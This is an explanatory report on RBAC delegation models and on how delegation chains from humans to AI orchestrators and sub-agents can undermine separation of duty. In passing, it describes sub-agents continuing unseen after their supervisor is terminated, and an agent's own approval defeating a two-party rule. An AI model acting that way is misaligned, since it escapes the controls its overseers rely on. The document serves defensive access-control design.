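# Delegation in role-based access control and how delegation chains to AI agents can defeat separation of duty

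## Roles, delegation and separation of duty: the terms and the problem

Role-based access control (RBAC) determines what people may do in a computer system by attaching rights to roles, such as accountant or duty nurse, and assigning people to those roles. Many organisations also require separation of duty, which means that no single person may carry out all the steps of a sensitive task. For example, the clerk who prepares a payment cannot also approve it. Many also allow delegation, which lets one party pass a right to another, for instance to cover a week of sick leave. The two conflict because separation of duty depends on who holds which right, and delegation changes who holds it. Access control researchers have written about this conflict since 2001. It now also arises with AI agents, which need some of their users' rights to do the work they are given and may pass some of those rights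 on to other agents.

### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) sets out RBAC96, the model from which most later work starts. A small payment office can illustrate its parts. Paula, a Preparer, fills in the supplier, the amount and the account number for each payment. Arthur, an Approver, compares each payment with the invoice and approves it or sends it back.

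Paula and Arthur are *users*. A *permission* allows one kind of action on one or more objects, here "prepare a payment" or "approve a payment". A *role* is a job function that ties a set of users to a set of permissions. Nobody gives Paula the permission to prepare payments directly. She is a member of the Preparer role, and the permission belongs to the role. When she leaves, the administrator removes her membership and adds her successor's, and the permissions stay where they are. Sandhu and colleagues write these links as two relations, with U, R and P for the sets of users, roles and permissions:

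- user assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, which lists who holds which role
- permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, which lists which permissions belong to which role

Both are many-to-many. Paula can hold several roles, and several people can be Preparers.

A *session* is what Paula opens when she logs in. She switches on some or all of her roles, and the session has the permissions of the roles that are switched on:

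permissions(s) = the union, over every role r active in s, of { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }

A session belongs to one user throughout, but its active roles can change while it runs. A user can therefore hold a role without activating it, and a rule can restrict either the holding or the activation. Someone with a powerful role can leave it inactive when they don't need it, which supports the principle of least privilege (nobody should work with more rights than the current task needs).

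Roles can also form a *hierarchy*, in which a senior role inherits every permission of the roles below it. Suppose the office adds a Finance Manager role above both Preparer and Approver. Whoever holds it can prepare a payment and approve it, without belonging directly to either junior role. Sandhu and colleagues noticed the same thing with a project supervisor placed above testers and programmers. They thought some organisations would accept this and others would not, and that the model should let each organisation choose. An auditor should at least know whether such a role exists.

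### Separation of duty and its four forms

Separation of duty is meant to make fraud harder. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) gives the example of a person who both creates and approves purchase orders, and who can therefore approve a phony order and pocket the money. If two people must act, the fraud requires a conspiracy, which is riskier for everyone in it. Separation of duty increases the number of people who must agree to steal, but it was never meant to stop them once they agree.

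Separation of duty is much older than computers. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, mentions the "two-man rule" of banks and armies and traces the idea's first appearance in computer security to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with observing that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. No single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the two-key lock, so the rule guards against honest mistakes too.

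In the general form given by Li and colleagues, a task has n steps and the policy requires at least k different users to complete it, where k is no larger than n. In the payment office, both numbers are two. Li and colleagues also take a purchasing example from Clark and Wilson's 1987 work on commercial security, in which the four steps are ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, checking the delivery and authorising payment. The company might require only three people overall, with a separate rule that whoever orders the goods never authorises the payment.

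The usual way to enforce such a policy is with a pair of *mutually exclusive roles*, meaning that the same user may not hold both, or may not use both together. Li and colleagues stress that this is a mechanism and that separation of duty is the goal, a distinction that much of the literature blurs. If somebody adds the permission to approve payments to the Preparer role, Paula can do both steps with that one role, without violating the exclusion between Preparer and Approver. To prevent this, Sandhu and colleagues suggest also requiring that a permission belong to at most one role in a mutually exclusive set.

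Separation of duty rules vary in strictness. Schaad's 2001 paper *Detecting Conflicts in a Role-based Delegation Model*, the first to test these rules against delegation in RBAC96, uses four forms from Simon and Zurko's survey.

| Form | What it forbids | In the payment office |
|---|---|---|
| Static | One user holding two mutually exclusive roles | Paula cannot become an Approver while she is a Preparer |
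| Simple dynamic | One user having two mutually exclusive roles active at the same time | Paula may hold both roles, but must switch one off before she switches the other on |
| Object-based | One user acting on the same object through two mutually exclusive roles | Paula may use both roles, but cannot approve payment 417 if she prepared it |
| Operational | One user holding, through mutually exclusive roles, every permission that a sensitive task needs | If releasing the money becomes a third step, Paula may prepare and release, but not hold the right to approve as well |

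Static separation is the easiest to enforce because the system only has to check role memberships. But Simon and Zurko call it impractical, since people often have good reasons to work in both roles. In a two-person office, for example, nobody could pay the suppliers while one employee was ill.

Simple dynamic separation does not stop Paula from preparing payment 417, switching roles and then approving it, because the two roles are never active at the same time. Li and colleagues therefore argue that a ban on simultaneous activation serves least privilege and is not suited to enforcing separation of duty. That seems right for payments, where the danger is that one person prepares and approves the same payment, however long the gap.

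Object-based separation deals with that danger directly, but it requires the system to record who did what to each payment. Simon and Zurko's version is stricter than Schaad's and bars a user from any second action on an object. They also describe a looser, history-based form, which lets a person do some of the steps on a payment but not all of them. In *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, Crampton (2003) divides separation-of-duty constraints into static, dynamic and historical ones, and says that any scheme for writing them must include the historical kind.

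Operational separation applies to the total set of permissions a person holds. With only two steps, it forbids the same thing as static separation, because anyone who holds both roles holds both permissions. It becomes useful with longer tasks. In Schaad's example, an accountant prepares a cheque, a supervisor signs it and a clerk dispatches it. An office short of staff might let the accountant dispatch cheques as well. The operational rule allows this as long as the accountant doesn't also gain the right to sign them.

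### Delegation, and how it differs from assignment

In the basic model, an administrator, often called a security officer, decides who holds which role. This is called *assignment*, whereas *delegation* is a decision by an ordinary user. Barka and Sandhu, in *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, describe delegation as one active entity giving another the authority to carry out functions on its behalf, and they list human-to-human, human-to-machine and machine-to-machine forms.

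The argument for allowing delegation is mostly that it saves time. Schaad, who had studied the access control system of a European bank, describes an employee who falls ill and needs a colleague to cover for a day. A formal request to the administrator may take longer than the illness, so he proposes letting peers pass roles to one another without needing administrative power. Zhang, Ahn and Chu (2003), in *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation*, make a similar case for a police department that works around the clock, where officers on one project need to bring in colleagues from another. Without delegation, a security officer would have to take part in every such collaboration. Zhang, Ahn and Chu also warn that users who find security a hindrance may bypass it.

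Suppose Arthur falls ill and delegates the Approver role to his colleague Nadia. Arthur is the *delegator* and Nadia the *delegatee*. A *grant* lets him keep the role as well, while a *transfer* removes it from him until he revokes the delegation.

Zhang and colleagues keep two lists for each role: original users, whom a security officer assigned, and delegated users, who received the role from somebody else. The role's members are everyone on either list: UA = UAO ∪ UAD, where O stands for original and D for delegated. For an ordinary permission check, Nadia is now an Approver exactly as Arthur was, because the check doesn't depend on how she got the role.

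If the office's rules allow it, Nadia can pass the role on to Tom. The ordered list Arthur, Nadia, Tom is a *delegation chain*. It always starts with the original holder, as does a "delegation path" in the work of Zhang and colleagues.

Two more terms describe the parties involved when somebody uses a delegated right. When Tom approves payment 417, he is the *performer*, the party that carries out the step. Arthur is the *source*, the party whose own right Tom is using. Nadia is neither, although Tom could not have acted without her. *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2008) introduces this distinction. It rules out onward delegation to keep its model simple, so the delegator and the source are always the same person. In a longer chain, the person who delegates to the performer is not the source.

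Knowing who performed an action is not enough to identify its source. For example, a second Approver, assigned to that role in the ordinary way, might also have received Arthur's role while he was ill. When she approves a payment, she could be using her own right or Arthur's, and the system that Wang and colleagues designed requires her to state which.

### Agents, orchestrators and sub-agents

In this report, an *AI agent* is a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions for somebody. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that retrieve information, invoke services and change records on a user's behalf. An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits up a task and hands parts of it to other agents, called *sub-agents*. Each agent can have its own identity and credentials.

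Say Paula tells an orchestrator to prepare this month's supplier payments. The orchestrator assigns one sub-agent to match invoices to orders and another to fill in the payment records. The first needs permission to read the invoices and orders, and the second needs the permission that Paula has as a Preparer. An agent does not acquire these permissions by receiving an instruction or by being connected to the right software. Zhou and Zhang separate the tools that an agent can invoke from the actions that it is allowed to take. A properly protected system will refuse the first request unless somebody supplies the rights along with the task, so Paula has to delegate some of her authority with the work.

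Paula has a harder time than Nadia did judging how much authority to hand over, because she states a goal and the agent picks the operations as it works. Its plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority, and it may find partway through that it needs another file or a different tool. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent which passes on part of a task should issue only the permissions that part requires, rather than its full set. This is a strict version of *narrowing*, the rule that a delegatee receives no more authority than the delegator holds.

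Recent papers describe this arrangement in terms similar to those of the older delegation research. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) borrows the legal notion of delegation and treats it as a relation between a human delegator and an agent, which may give portions of its authority to another agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) traces authority from user to orchestrator to sub-agent to tool, and defines the chain as a sequence ⟨p₀, p₁, …, pₙ⟩ in which p₀ is the human and each later party received its authority from the one before. Arthur, Nadia and Tom also fit that definition, but in Paula's chain only the first member is a person.

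Sandhu and colleagues noted in 1996 that RBAC96's concept of a user could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents", but they limited it to human beings for simplicity. Their treatment of separation of duty requires user identifiers and human beings to correspond one to one. If the same individual has two identifiers, they write, the separation controls break down. Paula, her orchestrator and its two sub-agents may have four identifiers, but Paula is the only person among them.

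### The problem

Companies are already being advised to split sensitive work between agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers, which recommends using several agents at compliance boundaries. In the guidance's example from financial services, one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it. This resembles the payment office with agents in place of the two people, but whether it gives the same protection depends on where the agents got their rights.

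The office could enforce static separation in the simplest way, by having the system check, whenever the administrator assigns a role, that the user does not already hold the other one. Arthur passes because his only role is Approver. He then delegates the role to a colleague, who delegates it to an agent. The check on Arthur did not cover the roles the colleague already held, the payments the agent had already prepared for Paula, or who gives the agent its instructions. Wang and colleagues describe a common and naive way of adding delegation to an existing system, in which a new module edits the record of who holds which role and the old access control module keeps consulting that record without taking delegation into account. Schaad concluded that once users can create new role memberships while the system is running, the system must check for conflicts at every delegation. If it tests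 a constraint only against the original delegator, the constraint can still hold for that delegator while one party further down the chain gains control of both steps of the same payment.

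## Choosing a delegation model: what is passed on, to whom and how far

The conflicts a system has to check for depend on what it lets users delegate. When Arthur delegates the Approver role to Nadia, he might keep it or lose it. He might delegate the whole role or just one permission from it, for a day or permanently, and Nadia might be allowed to pass it on. A designer has to settle these points before writing any separation-of-duty rule, because they determine how many parties can end up with the right to approve payments and whether anyone can trace how they got it.

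Barka and Sandhu made the first systematic list of these options in their 2000 framework. They name nine characteristics of a delegation, two of which concern revocation. The other seven are whether it is permanent, whether the delegator keeps the right, whether it covers the whole role, who carries it out, how many further steps it allows, how many people can receive it at once, and who has to agree. Even with only two settings each, nine characteristics give 512 combinations, so Barka and Sandhu dropped those that made little business sense. For permanent delegation, they kept one combination, in which the delegator personally hands over a whole role and loses it. For temporary delegation, they kept single-step grants of all or part of a role. They set onward delegation aside as "a very complicated issue".

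Four models turn these options into definite rules. Barka and Sandhu's *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions* defines RBDM0, the simplest, and their *Role-Based Delegation Model/ Hierarchical Roles (RBDM1)* adds role hierarchies. RDM2000, part of a rule-based framework by Zhang and colleagues, allows delegation in multiple steps. *PBDM*, by Zhang (a different Zhang), Oh and Sandhu (2003), lets users delegate individual permissions.

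| Model | What a user can delegate | Further delegation | What decides who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBDM0 | A whole role | None | The delegator's role and the delegatee's role |
| RBDM1 | A role, or one junior to it | None | The same, read through the role hierarchy |
| RDM2000 | A role, or one junior to it | Up to a maximum depth | The delegator's role, a condition on the delegatee's roles, and the depth |
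| PBDM0 and PBDM1 | Any mix of permissions and roles | Up to a maximum depth | As in RDM2000, plus a list of what the delegator may pass on |

None of these models was designed for AI agents. The 2000 framework defines a user as "a human being or an autonomous agent", but its examples are all professors and their assistants. Zhang and colleagues mention autonomous agents as possible users but limit RDM2000 to human beings, as RBAC96 does. The models still apply to agents fairly well, with some exceptions.

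### Grant or transfer

In all four models, a delegation is a grant. Barka and Sandhu prefer grants for temporary delegation because Arthur can review and correct what Nadia does, and can take over if she suddenly loses the role. The drawback is that one more person holds a sensitive right. A transfer keeps the number of holders constant, which matters where exactly one person should be able to act at a time, such as the officer in charge of a shift. Even after a temporary transfer, the delegator can still revoke it and remains responsible for what the delegatee does.

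Transfers are harder to enforce than grants. A grant only requires the system to add an entry, but a transfer also requires it to stop Arthur from using the role until he gets it back. The system must keep a record of his membership so that it can restore the role later, and it must deal with any session in which he already has the role active.

Role hierarchies make this worse. If the Finance Manager transfers the Approver role to Nadia, there may be no Approver membership to suspend, because the manager gets the Approver permissions through the senior role. The system would have to block each of those permissions for the manager alone and leave the manager's other permissions in place. The same problem arises if Arthur also holds the permission to approve payments through a second role.

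An orchestrator needs to delegate permissions by grant, so that it keeps them. If it transferred its permission to read invoices to one sub-agent, it could neither check the result nor give a second sub-agent the same permission. Granting a budget, however, raises the total that can be spent. If an orchestrator that may spend $10,000 grants the same allowance to each of two sub-agents, the three can spend $30,000 between them.

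Several recent designs therefore treat budgets more like transfers. In *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend and improve themselves, a parent agent lends part of its computing budget to a child. The runtime rejects any loan larger than what the parent has left, and the loan returns when the child retires. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) likewise caps a child's budget at what remains of the parent's. It seems sensible to use both models in one system, with grants for permissions and transfers for anything that runs out.

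### A whole role or part of one

In RBDM0, the simplest approach, an administrator lists pairs of roles in a relation called can-delegate. If the pair (Approver, Clerk) is on the list, any original Approver can make any original Clerk an Approver, with all of the role's permissions. This is easy to administer and audit because a delegated Approver has the same rights as any other. But if the Approver role also includes the right to change a supplier's bank details, Nadia gets that right even if she doesn't need it to cover for Arthur.

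As an extension, Barka and Sandhu divide each role's permissions into delegable and non-delegable ones. Original members have both kinds, and delegated members have only the delegable ones. This would keep the bank details away from Nadia. However, the administrator makes the division once for the whole role, and Arthur cannot change it for a particular delegation.

RBDM1 uses the role hierarchy to give the delegator more choice. For instance, a Finance Manager can delegate only the Preparer role and keep the rest. Delegation can go downwards, or sideways between unrelated roles. Upward delegation is pointless because the senior person already has the permissions.

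Hierarchies also make the rules harder to interpret. In an example from Barka and Sandhu, Alice leads an engineering project, Bob and Charlie are specialist engineers below her, and Dan is an ordinary engineer below them. A rule lets project leaders delegate to engineers, but Bob and Charlie are engineers only because their own roles are senior to Dan's. If the rule excludes such inherited members, Alice can delegate her role to Dan but not to his more senior colleagues. Barka and Sandhu chose the most liberal reading, which counts inherited membership for both the delegator and the delegatee. An auditor who counts only people assigned directly to the "engineer" role will undercount the possible delegatees.

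A careless choice of role has worse consequences in the payment office. If the Finance Manager delegates their whole role, that single delegation lets the delegatee perform both steps of every payment.

Delegating junior roles is only as precise as the roles that happen to exist. PBDM (permission-based delegation model) removes that limit. In PBDM0, its first version, the delegator creates a temporary role, puts permissions or whole roles into it, and assigns the delegatee to it. Zhang, Oh and Sandhu show a project leader giving a project member one permission, to change the schedule, together with the whole role of programming engineer. The administrator's rule for this has four parts:

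can_delegate(project leader, project member, {change schedule, programming engineer}, 1)

The first two are the delegator's role and the condition the delegatee must meet. The third lists what the delegator may pass on, and the last is the maximum depth.

The drawback is a set of small, short-lived roles that ordinary users create and the administrator does not manage. Zhang, Oh and Sandhu warn that in PBDM0 a malicious user could pass high-level permissions to a low-level user without the administrator noticing. Their second version, PBDM1, splits every role into a part that its members can delegate and a part that they cannot. The same people hold both parts, and only the administrator can move a permission from one part to the other. PBDM2 handles delegation from one role to another, so everyone in the receiving role gets the permissions. The administrator carries out each of these delegations,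 and individual users cannot start one.

Single-permission delegation also creates another way to get around mutually exclusive roles. Suppose Arthur puts the permission to approve payments into a temporary role, D1, and assigns Paula to it. She is still not an Approver, so she complies with the exclusion, but she can now approve the payments she prepares. To catch this, the designer would have to write the exclusion in terms of permissions, or make each temporary role inherit the exclusions of the role its permissions came from. Zhang, Oh and Sandhu left separation of duty to future work.

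An orchestrator should still delegate single permissions rather than whole roles, because sub-agents do narrow jobs and roles were designed around human jobs. Current products tend to have convenient defaults that amount to delegating the whole role unless someone chooses a part of it. According to OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, a custom sub-agent inherits its parent session's sandbox mode and connected tool servers unless its author specifies otherwise. In the agent software OpenClaw, sub-agents inherit their parent's tool policy.

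### One step or many

RBDM0 and RBDM1 allow only one step of delegation. Nadia can use the Approver role, but only Arthur and the other original members can delegate it. Every delegated Approver is therefore chosen directly by someone the administrator chose. The disadvantage is that if Nadia needs help while Arthur is too ill to be reached, she cannot delegate the role herself.

Barka and Sandhu sketch a two-step version of RBDM0 that adds a third list of members for those who received the role from a delegated member. A three-step version would presumably need a fourth list. The lists show how far each person is from an original member, but not who delegated to whom. With two original Approvers and several delegatees, nobody could tell from the lists whose right Tom is using when he approves a payment.

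RDM2000 solves this by recording each delegation as a link between two memberships. A membership is a pair of a user and a role, and the delegation relation, DLGT, contains entries of the form

((u, r), (u′, r′)) ∈ DLGT

which means that user u, acting in role r, delegated role r′ to user u′. The two roles can differ, since r′ may be junior to r. The system can follow these entries backwards to recover the delegation path, and the number of links in it is the depth. All the paths that start from the same original membership form a delegation tree.

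Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with their example of a police department, where John is a director in charge of two projects. He makes Cathy a lead officer on Project 1, and she brings in Mark and Lewis as collaborators. John separately makes David a collaborator on Project 2.

| Delegation | Delegatee's path | Delegatee's depth |
|---|---|---|
| John (director) to Cathy (lead, Project 1) | John, Cathy | 0 + 1 = 1 |
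| Cathy (lead, Project 1) to Mark (collaborator, Project 1) | John, Cathy, Mark | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Cathy (lead, Project 1) to Lewis (collaborator, Project 1) | John, Cathy, Lewis | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| John (director) to David (collaborator, Project 2) | John, David | 0 + 1 = 1 |

John has depth 0 because a security officer assigned his role. He is the root of the tree, Cathy and David are on the first level, and Mark and Lewis are on the second.

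To control who can delegate, the administrator writes rules in the relation can_delegate ⊆ R × CR × N. R is the set of roles, CR the set of prerequisite conditions and N the set of natural numbers, which here give the maximum depth. A prerequisite condition can combine roles with "and", "or" and "not". One of the police department's rules is

(lead on Project 1, police officer & participant officer on Project 2, 2) ∈ can_delegate

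Under this rule a lead on Project 1 can delegate that role, or any role junior to it, to a police officer who is also a participant officer on Project 2. When Cathy asks to make Mark a collaborator, the system checks that

1. Cathy has the lead role active in her session;
2. she may delegate it further, which John decided when he gave it to her;
3. a rule covers her role and the role she wants to delegate;
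4. Mark's current roles satisfy that rule's prerequisite condition;
5. Cathy's own depth is less than the rule's maximum.

A separate rule rejects the delegation if it would give Mark two conflicting roles.

Cathy passes the last test because her depth of 1 is less than the maximum of 2. If the maximum were 1, only original leads could use the rule, which would again be single-step delegation. If Cathy gave Mark the lead role, he would hold it at depth 2, the maximum, and could not use this rule to delegate it. He can't pass on the collaborator role he actually received either, because none of the department's example rules covers delegation by a collaborator.

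Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody can receive a role they already have, so each delegated membership in the tree has exactly one parent and one source. But a user can still get the same role twice through inheritance. If John delegates the director role to Deloris, who is already a lead on Project 1, she inherits the lead role as well, and so holds it through both her own assignment and John's. RBDM1 explicitly allows two people to delegate the same role to the same user. A designer must either prevent such overlaps or, as in the system of Wang and colleagues, make users state whose right they are using.

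Agents that spawn sub-agents need more than one step of delegation. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists the lack of built-in support for onward delegation as one reason why plain RBAC does not suit them. Products set different limits on nesting. OpenAI's documentation gives Codex a default nesting depth of 1, so a session can start sub-agents but they can't start their own. Anthropic updated its coding tool Claude Code in June 2026 to let sub-agents spawn sub-agents, according to *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026). OpenClaw allows five levels by default. These settings limit how deeply agents can nest, whatever rights they have, whereas RDM2000 can set a different depth for each role.

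*AGENTCAP* (2026), a permission system for agents, is closer to can_delegate. Each delegation needs an explicit rule that names the delegating and receiving agent types and sets a maximum depth. However, an agent's type is a weaker test than RDM2000's prerequisite condition on roles, where the payment office could write "not a Preparer". A rule based only on types cannot, by itself, exclude a sub-agent that has already prepared payments for Paula.

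### No limit, a yes or no, or a number

SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) is a scheme in which signed certificates attach permissions to cryptographic keys. In the 1990s, its designers split into three camps over how to limit further delegation, according to *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999).

The first view was that delegation should not be controlled at all. If Nadia may use a permission but not delegate it, she can still lend Tom her key or set up a service that signs whatever he sends, so the ban achieves nothing and may encourage worse security habits.

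The second camp wanted a yes-or-no flag on each delegation. Its example was the US Commerce Department, which might authorise a manufacturer to declare its own cryptographic software exportable. The department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would not let one manufacturer authorise another.

The third camp wanted to cap the number of delegation levels, to limit how far a permission could spread. SPKI's original design had such a cap, but the group dropped it in favour of the flag because nobody could predict the right number. A user can always need one more level, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop. The group admitted that the argument for no control had logical appeal, but assumed that people would value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying.

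This assumption looks weaker for agents, which exchange requests all the time. A sub-agent that may not delegate its permission can still carry out another agent's requests. The record then shows the sub-agent acting alone, so the chain looks shorter than it was. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* argues against restrictions on further delegation with swarms of sub-agents in mind, and discusses both SPKI's flag and depth limits. The foundation also lists seven properties that delegation should have. They require that a delegatee be able to delegate in turn and that each delegator be able to name a responsible party, but they don't include a limit on depth.

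The case for no control is strongest for routine permissions, such as reading invoices, where the main effect of banning further delegation is that the office loses an accurate record of who used the permission. The case is weaker for the right to approve payments, because the office, like the Commerce Department, wants to deal with each Approver directly. A flag that forbids further delegation will not stop Nadia from approving whatever Tom tells her to, but the approval will be recorded under her name.

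A designer can set the delegation flag separately for each right. ServiceNow's *Prevent a role from being delegated* describes a version of this in business software, where an administrator can clear a "Can delegate" box for any role. By default, users cannot delegate the administrator role or the role that lets them delegate. SPKI's flag is narrower and controls only whether someone who has received a right may pass it on.

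In Zhang and colleagues' model, the administrator's rule sets the maximum depth, and each delegator sets a flag that determines whether a particular delegatee can delegate further. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a system for agents, provides both controls with a single number. Every grant carries a remaining depth, a child grant's depth must be lower than its parent's, and a grant with depth zero allows no further delegation. A parent with four levels left can give one child three and another zero. Because the depth is stored in the grant, the system does not have to search a tree to work it out.

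### Why a depth limit does not limit the number of delegatees

A maximum depth limits the length of each delegation path but not the number of paths. With a maximum depth of 1, John could still delegate the role of Project 1 lead to 500 officers. Ellison et al. made this objection to integer control, and Zhang et al. repeat it.

Zhang and colleagues are only partly right to expect their flag to restrict the width of the tree. John can use it to prevent his 500 delegatees from adding branches of their own, but it does not stop him from appointing a 501st. A designer who wants to limit width has to set a maximum number of delegatees per delegator or members per role.

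If each party can delegate to at most w others, and the maximum depth is d, the largest possible number of delegatees is

w + w² + … + w^d

OpenClaw limits both the number of active children per agent and the depth of the tree, each to five by default. That allows 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents at once below a single starting agent. Reducing the depth to two cuts this to 30. The limit on children counts only active ones, so the total over a long job could be higher. Codex instead caps the total number of open agent threads, at six by default, regardless of the tree's shape.

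The number of parties holding an approval right matters for separation of duty because the system must check each holder's other rights. For many permissions, though, the amount of damage matters more than the number of agents, so a shared budget works better than a limit on their number. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, sets aside each sub-agent's spending limit from its parent's remaining budget and also debits the parent for whatever the sub-agent spends. The sub-agents together therefore can't spend more than the first agent's limit, however many there are.

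This works because the system adds up spending across branches. If it only required each child's ceiling to be no higher than its parent's, ten sub-agents with ceilings of $1,000 each could together spend $10,000 under a parent allowed $1,000. *Bounded Agents* proposes ceilings on six quantities, including depth, irreversible effects and computing cost, and these ceilings can only decrease along the chain. The infrastructure keeps the tally, so agents cannot negotiate their own limits. Implementers should check that the tally covers the whole tree, not just the path to each agent.

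### Permanent or temporary

In the 2000 framework, a permanent delegation makes the delegatee a replacement for the delegator. If Arthur moves to another department and permanently delegates the Approver role to Nadia, he loses it and only the security officer can give it back. This saves the administrator some work, but it comes close to letting employees appoint their own successors. An office that relies on separation of duty probably shouldn't allow it for roles that initiate or approve payments.

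Temporary delegations need an end date, which can be hard to choose. Barka and Sandhu point out that a delegatee keeps rights that are no longer needed if the period is too long, and that work can stop halfway if it is too short. RBDM0 attaches a duration to every delegation. In RDM2000 the duration is optional, and a delegation without one lasts until somebody revokes it. This default is dangerous because people forget to revoke delegations. In a more typical use, from the RDM2000 prototype for the police, a lead officer takes on a reserve officer for 30 days.

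An orchestrator may be unable to predict whether a sub-agent will need its permissions for two minutes or twenty, so it makes sense to tie the delegation to the task as well as to a time limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials called macaroons, to which an orchestrator can add a task identifier, a time limit or a maximum number of uses before passing them on.

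*L3M* treats spawning agents as a separate right with three levels. At "off", an agent cannot start others. At "drive", it can start only children that the runtime retires when the call that started them returns. At "persist", its children can outlive that call. "Drive" should be enough for most orchestrators. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* adds the rule that a child's rights may not expire later than its parent's. Without some such rule, sub-agents can carry on unseen after someone terminates their supervisor agent, a failure that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes.

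### Who has to agree

Barka and Sandhu distinguish bilateral delegation, which the delegatee must accept, from unilateral delegation, which takes effect without the delegatee's consent. Unilateral delegation can be abused. For example, if each user has a storage quota, someone can create large files and delegate them to a colleague until the colleague runs out of space. Barka and Sandhu therefore assume that both sides agree to a temporary delegation. They also allow a third party to delegate on an absent member's behalf, though the third party usually can't choose themselves as the delegatee.

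In the RDM2000 prototype, users send their requests to a central service, which applies the rules, records the result and notifies both parties. It does not require the delegatee to accept the delegation. A central service makes rules easy to change and records easy to keep, but it has to handle every request, and if it goes down, nobody can delegate.

A sub-agent's consent does not protect much, because the orchestrator usually creates the sub-agent for the task and writes its instructions. The consent of the person whose rights are being delegated matters more. In *AESP*, a human signs the certificate and policy of every sub-agent, and a parent agent can't approve its sub-agents' requests. This gives the human control over a handful of agents with spending power. It would not work for OpenClaw's theoretical 3,905 agents, because people asked to sign that often would soon stop reading what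 they sign. A designer could require a signature only for delegations of sensitive rights and use rules to decide the rest.

*Overlaying Governance* also includes group delegation, which is valid only if a set number of parties approve it, such as two out of three. In the payment office, Arthur could then delegate the right to approve payments only if another manager agreed. This applies separation of duty to the delegation itself, and it has the same weakness, because Arthur could make the delegation alone if his own agent could supply the second approval.

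## Setting administrative rules for who assigns roles to users and agents

Every delegation chain starts with a right that an administrator gave to someone. Arthur can delegate the Approver role to Nadia only because a security officer once made him an Approver. Suppose the delegation rule excludes Preparers, and Nadia is not a Preparer when Arthur delegates to her. If another officer makes her a Preparer the next day, she holds both roles, although everyone followed the rules. A designer therefore has to limit what administrators, as well as delegators, can do. The two kinds of rule are closely related, and Wang and Osborn (2006) treat the right to delegate as a limited administrative role in *Delegation in the Role Graph Model*.

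A small office can leave all role assignments to one careful security officer, but larger organisations may have hundreds or thousands of roles and tens or hundreds of thousands of users, with many administrators sharing the work. For these organisations, *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) proposes using RBAC to manage itself. Administrators hold *administrative roles*, and rules limit what each role can change.

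### ARBAC97: rules for each administrator

In several existing systems, a junior security officer effectively owned certain roles. The officer could put anyone into them, remove anyone and change their permissions. ARBAC97 (administrative RBAC '97) splits these powers into three parts, which cover the users in a role, the permissions of a role, and the role hierarchy. The part for users has two relations:

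- can_assign ⊆ AR × CR × 2^R
- can_revoke ⊆ AR × 2^R

AR is the set of administrative roles, and 2^R is the collection of all sets of ordinary roles. CR is the set of prerequisite conditions, as in can_delegate. The entry can_assign(a, c, S) lets a member of administrative role a assign any user who meets condition c to any role in S. The entry can_revoke(a, S) lets a member of administrative role a remove any user from any role in S, with no prerequisite condition and regardless of who made the original assignment.

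Sandhu and colleagues illustrate this with an engineering department. Everyone in the department has the role ED, and the director has the role DIR. Project 1 has engineers (E1), production engineers (PE1), quality engineers (QE1) and a project lead (PL1). A project security officer (PSO1) handles most assignments, and a department security officer (DSO) has wider powers.

| Administrative role | Prerequisite condition | Roles it can assign |
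|---|---|---|
| PSO1 | ED | E1 |
| PSO1 | ED ∧ ¬QE1 | PE1 |
| PSO1 | ED ∧ ¬PE1 | QE1 |
| PSO1 | PE1 ∧ QE1 | PL1 |
| DSO | ED | (ED, DIR) |

The last entry is a *role range*. It covers every role between ED and DIR in the hierarchy, and the round brackets exclude the two endpoints (a square bracket would include one). If the department adds a third project between ED and DIR, the DSO can assign its roles without anyone editing the table. This is convenient, but an administrator's powers can also grow unnoticed as a result. An auditor should list the roles in each range again whenever the hierarchy changes.

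The second and third rows let PSO1 make someone a production engineer or a quality engineer, but not both. The DSO has no such restriction. PSO1 can promote someone to project lead only after a more senior administrator has given that person both roles. An office that wants mutual exclusion to apply to every administrator needs a separate constraint, which ARBAC97 allows. An assignment then has to satisfy both can_assign and the constraint.

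Prerequisite conditions apply only when a role is assigned. If PSO1 makes Bob a production engineer and the DSO later makes him a quality engineer, he keeps the first role even though he no longer meets its condition. Sandhu and colleagues think this is right, because an administrator may have good reasons for the later change. For someone who is leaving gradually, they suggest a "frozen" role. If every can_assign rule in the department excludes users with that role, a frozen user can finish current work but can't receive new roles.

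ARBAC97's rules for assigning permissions to roles work the same way, with conditions on which roles already have the permission. The payment office could use them to stop an administrator from giving the Preparer role permission to approve payments. Mutual exclusion between the two roles would not prevent this.

### Administrative scope: powers derived from the hierarchy

ARBAC97 needs five relations, and somebody has to keep them consistent with the role hierarchy. Crampton and Loizou, in *Administrative Scope*, instead work out an administrator's powers from the hierarchy itself. They define the administrative scope of a role r as

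S(r) = { s ∈ R : s ≤ r and ↑s \ ↑r ⊆ ↓r }

Here ↑s means s and all the roles senior to it, and ↓r means r and all the roles junior to it. A role s is in the scope of r if every path upwards from s passes through r. A change to s then can't affect, through inheritance, any role unrelated to r.

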